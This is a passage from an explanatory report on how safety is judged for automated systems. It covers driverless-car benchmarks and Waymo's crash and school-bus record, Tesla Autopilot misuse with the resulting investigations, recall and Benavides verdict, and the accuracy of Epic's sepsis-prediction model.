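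A vehicle can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose human drivers in a city have four injury crashes per million miles, and drunk, distracted and speeding drivers have half of those crashes but drive only 10% of the miles. The other drivers then have two crashes in 0.9 million miles, or about 2.2 per million. The three vehicles below are also hypothetical.

| Vehicle | Better than average (4.0) | Careful and competent (2.2) | Free from unreasonable risk |
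|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi with 3 injury crashes per million miles | Pass | Fail | Depends on how easily the maker could have prevented them |
| Robotaxi with 1 injury crash per million miles that drives past stopped school buses | Pass | Pass on crash rate, fail on behaviour | Fail, if the maker could fix the fault |
| Empty delivery pod, top speed 15 mph, with 5 crashes per million miles that cause only bruises | Fail | Fail | Arguably pass |

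The careful-driver standard is ambiguous when applied to the second robotaxi. The car crashes less than half as often as careful drivers do, but it will pass a bus while children are getting off, which no careful driver would do.

The UK government defines the standard of a careful and competent driver by describing how such a driver behaves. Its ten draft principles cover matters such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. The agency that runs British driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework to driverless cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping. Under that approach, a careful and competent driver would be one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

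The UN rules leave more of the choice to manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance would let a manufacturer compare its system with a reference driver, assess the system's behaviour, or do both, as long as it explains its method. The guidance does not rank these approaches. A manufacturer whose cars have a low crash rate but sometimes drive oddly would prefer the comparison with a reference driver, while one whose cars drive well but have covered few miles would prefer the assessment of behaviour. Consumer Reports calls the human benchmark sound as a general concept but insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it.

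### Rules without a number

A UN forum on vehicle regulation approved the global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Canada and the UK, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries regulate cars differently. The first is a regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the countries concerned on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The second is a global technical regulation, and each country decides whether and how to put it into its own law. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, almost certainly won't adopt this text as domestic law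 (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Its requirements for driving are written in words, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". An investigator can apply that sentence to a particular crash, but it doesn't help an authority decide beforehand whether a car will crash too often.

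The UK government considered setting a numerical safety target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, and decided against it. It argues in *Automated vehicles* that British trials will be too small to show whether a car meets such a target, that local collision records are not always reliable, and that crash statistics arrive too late to inform a decision made before the car goes on sale. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

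### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving a numerical test based on deaths would take. They started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also reports.

Write r for that rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. If a fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse, the fleet has to drive so far that this chance falls to 5%:

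e^(−rn) = 0.05, and therefore n = −ln 0.05 / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

The same formula gave the 60,000 photographs required for the mushroom app and the 600 calls required for the emergency queue. Driverless cars need a much larger sample only because deaths are much rarer per mile than errors are per photograph. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive the required distance. That distance doubles on roads half as deadly as the American average, so a fleet must drive farther in countries with safer roads to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

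The test would also fail many fleets that deserve to pass.

| Fleet's true death rate | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3.0 | 5% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| One fifth | 0.6 | 55% |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

One death doesn't prove that the fleet is dangerous, but it raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 580 million. Measuring a human-level death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths along the way. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles autonomously, according to Fortune (2016).

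Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, has now driven that far. It had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the four million miles a week it reported earlier, it would have passed 275 million in early July and reached about 360 million by the start of December.

Reaching the distance isn't enough to draw a conclusion about deaths, because the formula applies only if there were none. Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its figures for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone imply about three such crashes, so there can't have been many fatal ones, although the figures leave out cases for which the company hasn't yet obtained a police report.

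Even a count of zero would be hard to compare with RAND's figure. RAND's figure includes motorways and rural roads, while Waymo's published comparison covers only city streets. RAND's figure is the number of people killed per mile, whereas Waymo reports the number of its vehicles involved in crashes per mile, whoever was at fault. Waymo's miles also come from many versions of the software, most of which are no longer in use.

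### Waymo's injury record

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are common enough to count. The table below uses Waymo's figures to June 2026, with the expected and actual numbers calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals come from applying the Poisson method, a standard way to handle counts of rare events, to the Waymo crashes and treating the human rate as exact.

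| Crashes with | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The newest peer-reviewed paper behind this method, also by Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and reports 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. A study with the insurer Swiss Re provides a partial check because it uses insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with recent car models only, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The study isn't fully independent, since Swiss Re worked with Waymo and used its data, but Waymo also publishes its crash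 list and mileage for other researchers to check.

The figures for human drivers come from police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because human drivers have about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in the San Francisco data as in the Phoenix data. Waymo also raises the human figure for crashes causing any injury, to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Even without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

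Some of the detailed results are much less certain. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but average drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than average would have had none about 15% of the time. Rear-end crashes causing any injury fell by only 48%, compared with 96% for those at junctions. The cities where Waymo operates have little snow. The comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, so it would not count a cyclist who swerves around a badly stopped robotaxi and hits a van.

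The biggest limit for British or UN purposes is that Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk ones, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Its cars are clearly safer than the average driver, and they may well pass the careful-driver test too. If careless drivers covered 10% of the miles, they would have to cause about 84% of injury crashes for the remaining drivers to match Waymo's rate. That seems unlikely, but this conclusion is an inference and applies only to Waymo's cars.

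### What a safety case adds

Mileage data come from cars already on the road, and they can't show that later software updates are safe. Developers therefore also try to demonstrate safety with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, relies on this method. It lists many topics that a safety case has to address, but leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer.

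A safety case begins with one broad claim, for instance that a robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk in a certain city. The developer breaks the claim into narrower ones, hazard by hazard, until a test, an analysis or a record supports each one. The developer also has to argue that the evidence is relevant, for example that a simulated school bus looks enough like a real one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles. The developer tests the car in 3,000 realistic encounters without an error, which shows with 95% confidence that it fails fewer than one time in 1,000. It would then pass a bus illegally at most once in five million miles. If a child is in the car's path in one of every 100 illegal passes, and one in ten of those children dies, this hazard causes at most one death per five billion miles. Showing this by road driving alone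 would take about 15 billion miles without such a death.

The reduction comes from assumptions. The calculation treats the car's errors and the child's position as independent, but the parked van that blocks the car's view of the bus may also hide the child. The calculation also leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of.

The UN rules centre on the safety case and add several requirements to guard against such mistakes. Manufacturers must define the roads, weather and speeds the system is designed for, and show that their simulations are credible. They must run an audited safety management system and fit each car with a data recorder. After release, they must monitor the cars, report serious occurrences and use what they learn to revise the list of hazards. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair explained that the drafts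 rely more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

Waymo likewise uses its crash statistics to check past performance, and its safety case and internal approval criteria to decide whether new software is safe enough to release.

Someone other than the manufacturer still has to review the safety case critically. Under the UN rules, authorities can examine the evidence and ask for audits, demonstrations or more tests. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports warns that their safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless the regulator or an independent expert evaluates them. As with ISO 14971, a carefully prepared file can support a criterion that is too lax.

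### The school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin found that Waymo's cars often didn't. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October after media coverage of a similar incident in Atlanta. On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the district about a software update. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district had documented 19 incidents, five of them after that letter.

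In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles and tested its software with school buses in Austin, but its vehicles kept passing school buses illegally. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, put the total at 24 violations, including one on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, then began its own inquiry. Education Week (2026) reports 23 violations in Austin and another nine in Atlanta since May 2025.

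NewsNation's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus incidents* reports no injuries, though children were visible in six of the videos that a local television station reviewed. Because nobody was hurt, these incidents do not affect the injury figures in the table above. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's statement, made when it announced the recall, that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That statement can be true even if the cars are dangerous around school buses.

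Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and calculating a failure rate from the 24 incidents would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. But the regulator could act without showing that Waymo was worse than human drivers. The recall concerned a specific fault that the company could correct, and regulators can use a test of unreasonable risk to identify a fault that a comparison of averages misses. Software faults differ from human ones because every car with the same version is likely to repeat the mistake, though a good fix can also reach all of them at once.

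### Who bears the remaining risk

As with the emergency-call tool, a better average can hide a new danger to a small group. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, while average drivers would have had 93 over the same distance. Suppose one in 100 of those 93 crashes, or about one, would have involved a child near a school bus. If driverless cars tripled that risk, Waymo's total would rise to about nine or ten, which is still about 90% fewer than average drivers would have had.

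The published results show that the benefit extends beyond passengers. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. No company has had enough crashes to calculate similar figures for wheelchair users or six-year-olds, so protecting them depends on tests of specific situations.

Under the draft British principles, driverless cars should improve road safety "for all" and avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The draft doesn't specify what increase would be disproportionate. A small increase for one group may be hard to avoid because driverless cars make new kinds of mistakes, but a manufacturer that knows about the increase and can remove it cheaply would find it difficult to defend under this principle.

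### The cost of waiting

Strict criteria keep human drivers, who also kill people, on the road for longer. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has estimated that its fleet prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The UK government declined to set a standard above that of a careful human driver because it expected a higher one to delay the safety benefits.

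In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American adults said safety standards should be stricter for driverless cars than for ordinary ones, and 3% said they should be less strict.

Waymo's estimate assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by an average local driver, but a robotaxi trip that replaces a train trip adds some risk. The RAND comparison covers only totals, so it can't be used to rebut an objection about who bears the risk. It is still a strong argument against a general requirement that would keep a much safer fleet off the road for years.

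This argument has less force against the Austin district's actual request, which was that Waymo stop driving on school-day mornings and afternoons, when children use the buses. By Waymo's figures, average drivers in Austin have 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles, and its own cars have had none. If the pause moved two million miles a year to human drivers, it would add about one serious-injury crash every three years. A pause of a few months would cause a small fraction of one such crash on average, and would give Waymo time to show that its next fix worked before its cars returned to the road at those times.

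## Driver assistance: when instructions for proper use did not prevent misuse

Driver-assistance systems rely on the driver to watch the road, so the instruction to stay attentive is part of their safety design. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented case of such an instruction failing to prevent misuse. Tesla told drivers to pay attention, but some didn't, and a US regulator and a Florida jury both concluded that Tesla should have done more.

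### What Tesla told drivers

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they count as Level 2 on the automation scale set by SAE, an engineering society, which means the driver must supervise at all times.

Tesla wrote in the owner's manual, available on the car's touchscreen, that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". Drivers had to enable it in a menu while parked, and each time they engaged it, the car displayed a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel. If they ignored enough warnings, the car switched Autopilot off, which Tesla calls a strikeout.

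The software did not enforce the rule about roads. Drivers could engage Autopilot on a two-lane country road. Autopilot capped the cruising speed there at 45 mph, but drivers could override the cap with the accelerator while the car kept steering.

Drivers could also easily undo a strikeout. George McGee, whose crash led to the Florida case, had 23 strikeouts in three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and continue driving with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

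### The federal investigation

NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It had reviewed 956 crashes when it closed the investigation in April 2024. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 were of three types.

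| Type of crash | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The car hit something in its path that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard |
| Loss of grip | 145 | The car left the road in slippery conditions, such as on a wet surface |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's own steering switched off Autosteer, apparently unnoticed, while cruise control stayed on |

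Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. In 109 frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. At 65 mph, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds, and a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road can stop in about 105 metres. But in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

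These drivers had passed Tesla's checks on their engagement. For most of the period, the checks relied mainly on the force of a hand on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that did much of the driving. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. Other systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed, which encouraged drivers to stay involved. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's approach created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

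The case against Autopilot's design is that many of these crashes were avoidable and the car's attention checks had not kept drivers ready to avoid them. The investigation does not establish whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because that would require a crash rate and Tesla does not learn of every crash. It mostly receives data when an airbag or similar device deploys, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag deployment.

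### The recall and whether it worked

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autosteer. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company accepted that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but added that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis. It sent out the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five parts:

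- an optional setting in which accidental steering switches off cruise control as well as Autosteer, so that the car slows noticeably;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver engages Autopilot;
- a one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera;
- larger and higher warnings on the screens of two models.

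By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the cars had the update, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls of physical parts come close to that rate, but it doesn't measure whether drivers with the update pay attention.

On the day NHTSA closed its first inquiry, it opened a second into whether the remedy was adequate. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, nine of them frontal. When its test centre covered the cabin camera, it found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA also criticises the optional setting, which owners had to turn on themselves and could easily turn off. Testers changed it while driving.

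Twenty crashes in four and a half months may be an improvement on the year to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, about four times the rate. The comparison is too rough to show that the recall helped, because Tesla installed the update gradually and the 20 came from a preliminary count. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion. Tesla still did not limit Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

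### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

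The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not warn McGee of them or apply the emergency brakes. He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds at that speed.

McGee testified that he knew he had to drive safely and react to stop signs himself, even with Autopilot on. He also testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. He understood the rule and still expected the car to make up for his lapse, so stating the rule more clearly might not have changed much.

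Tesla said that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot and "was caused by a distracted driver" (Fortune, 2025). The victims' side had sued McGee separately and settled. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury hear the claims about design and warnings. The warnings claim survived partly because information about the risks might be hard to find in a touchscreen manual, according to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that one theory of defective design was that drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it was not designed to handle.

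In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

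Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Part of the dispute is over how to apply Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times compensatory damages. Bloom based the cap on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would allow up to $387 million. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues for basing it on Tesla's share alone, which would allow at most $127.7 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

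Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. With the same division of fault, a driver suing Tesla would have collected nothing in most states, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Liability therefore puts much less pressure on a manufacturer to protect its customers from their own misuse than to protect bystanders.

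### The name, and Tesla's newer software

NHTSA objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, while rivals use words such as "assist". One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that she had no empirical data that the name confused users. However, in a 2019 survey of about 2,000 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called Autopilot, compared with at most 33% for four other product names. In Tesla's own survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. If the same share of the recalled cars' owners thought so, that would be about 140,000 people.

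California treated Tesla's product names as a consumer protection issue. In December 2025, its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's ruling that Tesla's marketing of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had broken state law. Tesla avoided a sales suspension in the state by changing its marketing. Officials can check compliance by reading advertisements, which is much easier than measuring drivers' attention, but the order did not change the cars' software.

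Full Self-Driving, or FSD, also handles city streets, and despite its name it requires constant supervision. NHTSA has two main investigations open:

- **Poor visibility.** The agency is examining whether FSD fails to notice when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras, and so fails to warn the driver. NHTSA (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, which must precede any demand for a recall, as KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains.
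- **Traffic violations.** NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million vehicles. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the agency started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes, and that some cars had run red lights or driven against oncoming traffic.

In the first investigation, the car may not give the warning that the proper-use rule depends on. If the screen looks normal, a driver can't be expected to know that a camera is no longer detecting the road.

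Outsiders can't easily judge how common such failures are. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes heavily redacted federal records that don't establish whether the software contributed to the deaths. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) accuses Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading safety statistics and warns that such claims may affect how drivers use it.

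### From "pay attention" to checkable limits

UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for driver-assistance systems that reflect much of this experience. It applies in countries that use UN vehicle approvals, including EU members, the UK and Japan, but not in the United States. It requires manufacturers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse and specifies several of the measures for doing so.

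| Measure | Autopilot in the 2019 crash | After the 2023 recall | UN Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on where it works | Advice in the manual; speed cap off highways | No limit on roads; stricter checks near traffic controls | The manufacturer declares the system's limits, and the system must try to detect when it reaches them |
| Driver monitoring | Hand on the wheel | Hand on the wheel, plus a cabin camera in cars that have one | Both hands-on and visual monitoring |
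| Warnings | Messages and chimes | Larger text on some models | A request to look at the road after at most five seconds of looking away, then stronger alerts |
| Lockout | Driver could reset it by parking | One week after three or five strikeouts | No reactivation for the rest of the drive after repeated or prolonged inattention |
| Marketing | No specific rule for driver assistance | Unchanged by the recall | No misleading description of what the system can do |

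A test engineer can check the five-second rule with a stopwatch. Checking the requirement to detect the system's limits takes more judgement, because a car may easily recognise a motorway but fail to recognise black ice.

Consumer ratings have put pressure on manufacturers where the law sets no requirements. In March 2024, IIHS rated 14 systems on safeguards such as gaze monitoring, escalating alerts and lockouts. It rated one "acceptable", two "marginal" and eleven "poor", including Autopilot and FSD. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, scores how well a system drives and how well it keeps the driver engaged, and counts only the lower score. In 2020 a Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for its driving assistance and 36 for driver engagement, so the 36 counted. This rule penalises the mismatch NHTSA later described, because a manufacturer can't make up for weak monitoring with better steering.

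### How drivers adapt to reminders

In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people who had never used Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. Drivers responded to most warnings within a few seconds, so the reminders worked very well when judged by compliance.

But the drivers also learned how the reminders worked. Over the month, they looked away and did other things more often around the time of an alert, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner after it stopped. They seem to have treated the reminder partly as a timer. About half the warnings came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it firmly enough for the sensor to register, and people learn to satisfy the sensor when warnings are wrong that often.

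A companion study followed 29 people using a Volvo system for four weeks. They were distracted more often with the assistance on than without it. Both samples were small, and the participants knew that cameras were recording them. If being recorded affected their behaviour, it probably made them more careful than usual.

### The warned adult and the predictable mistake

Everyone in the *Benavides* case agreed that McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up. In their brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies defend Tesla on this basis. They argue that a manufacturer owes customers a reasonably safe product, not one that can't hurt anybody, and has no duty to warn of a danger as obvious as hunting for a phone at 62 mph. The plaintiffs wanted Tesla to restrict where Autopilot would engage, monitor the driver with a camera, and add automatic braking for obstacles outside the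 lane. None of these features was standard in 2019, and the braking feature could have made cars stop for nonexistent threats and be hit from behind. The Chamber and its allies also warn of a perverse incentive, since Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance. Chatbot companies make a related argument when they point to their terms of use.

The argument about incentives is the strongest, but it assumes that Autopilot makes cars safer. Good evidence supports the safety benefit of automatic emergency braking, which acts when the driver fails to. The evidence for systems that steer continuously is much weaker, and IIHS reported in 2024 finding little sign that they prevent crashes. A court can hold a company responsible for a continuous steering system without discouraging automatic emergency braking.

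The argument about 2019 technology is only partly right. General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017, which used a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped, divided highways. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better. Tesla did not respond. These measures were unusual, but a careful company would have known about them.

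The danger was also less obvious than the brief suggests. Drivers already know that an ordinary car will leave the road if they let go of the wheel. But when Autopilot had steered correctly for hundreds of miles, drivers had daily evidence that looking down was safe, and this weakened the habit of watching the road that the instructions relied on.

Causation is a harder problem for the plaintiffs. Their experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and drivers in ordinary cars also run that stop sign. Restricting the roads where Autopilot could be used would not have stopped him from accelerating, but it would have made him steer. A driver who has to steer along a dark road can't search the floor for long, but nobody can prove what McGee would have done.

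The jury divided the fault, which shows that responsibility doesn't have to fall on one party. The defence that a driver was an adult who had been warned works best when the person who ignored the warning is the one who gets hurt. Benavides Leon never saw the manual and had no way to accept the risk. Tesla also had a record of the strikeouts and could change two million cars with one update, which no individual driver could do. When a manufacturer can see a pattern of misuse and has a practical way to stop it, treating that misuse as a design fault seems right.

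Not every misuse is a design fault. In July 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that a driver in Texas whose car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Better attention monitoring might not have helped.

### Warnings and limits compared

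No large trial has compared crash rates under warnings alone with those under limits on where or how long drivers can use a system. The best direct comparison comes from seat belts. American cars of the 1973 model year had a buzzer and light to remind drivers to buckle up, while most 1974 models had an interlock that kept the car from starting until they did. Leon Robertson of IIHS observed belt use of about 28% in the cars with reminders and 59% in those with the interlock, which means two in five drivers had found a way round it.

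A warning can work nearly as well as a limit if it is hard to ignore. In a later IIHS experiment with drivers who didn't always wear a belt, a persistent alarm raised belt use by about a third, roughly as much as a device that limited the car's speed. The difference between a warning and a limit therefore depends partly on how inconvenient it is to ignore the warning, and McGee's chimes delayed him by only a few seconds at the roadside.

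The week-long suspension in the recall is a heavier penalty. An expert for the plaintiffs thought it would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended that day. If his 23 strikeouts had come at a steady rate and he had not changed his habits, he would have been locked out 26% to 37% of the time. That is under half the time, so her conclusion depends on whether his strikeouts came in clusters or the threat of losing Autopilot would have made him more careful.

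Limits on how a system can be used don't necessarily correct what drivers believe about it. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, 53% of those with Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of those with a Nissan system. Super Cruise had stricter safeguards than Autopilot, yet its users were more confident. Their confidence may be harmless while the driver-monitoring camera and the road restriction are working, but it makes the system more dependent on them.

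A limit also lasts only if drivers tolerate it. The 1974 seat-belt interlock annoyed so many people that within a year Congress barred the regulator from requiring it. Some drivers could not start their cars because of a bag of groceries on the passenger seat. Suspending driver assistance for people who repeatedly ignore warnings affects far fewer drivers than restricting everyone, provided the sensor can distinguish an inattentive driver from one with a light grip on the wheel.

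## Hospital AI: what falls to the organisation that deploys it

Tesla could see how drivers misused Autopilot and could change every car with one update. A company that sells a warning system to hospitals doesn't know how sick each hospital's patients are, how many nurses work at night or who answers an alert. Part of the duty to protect life therefore falls to the hospital as deployer. The best-studied example is a model that warns of sepsis.

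Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early antibiotics save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

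The researchers' main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About one in eight alerts, 843 in total, were correct. Over the ten and a half months of the study, the model flagged an average of 22 patients a day, fewer than three of whom had sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of those with sepsis. Only 183 of the flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

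In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two accuracy figures. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had answered a less useful question. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

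*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first model, so it was as accurate as Epic had reported at some hospitals and worse than chance at one or more.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical technique, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first.

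| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Area under the curve | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

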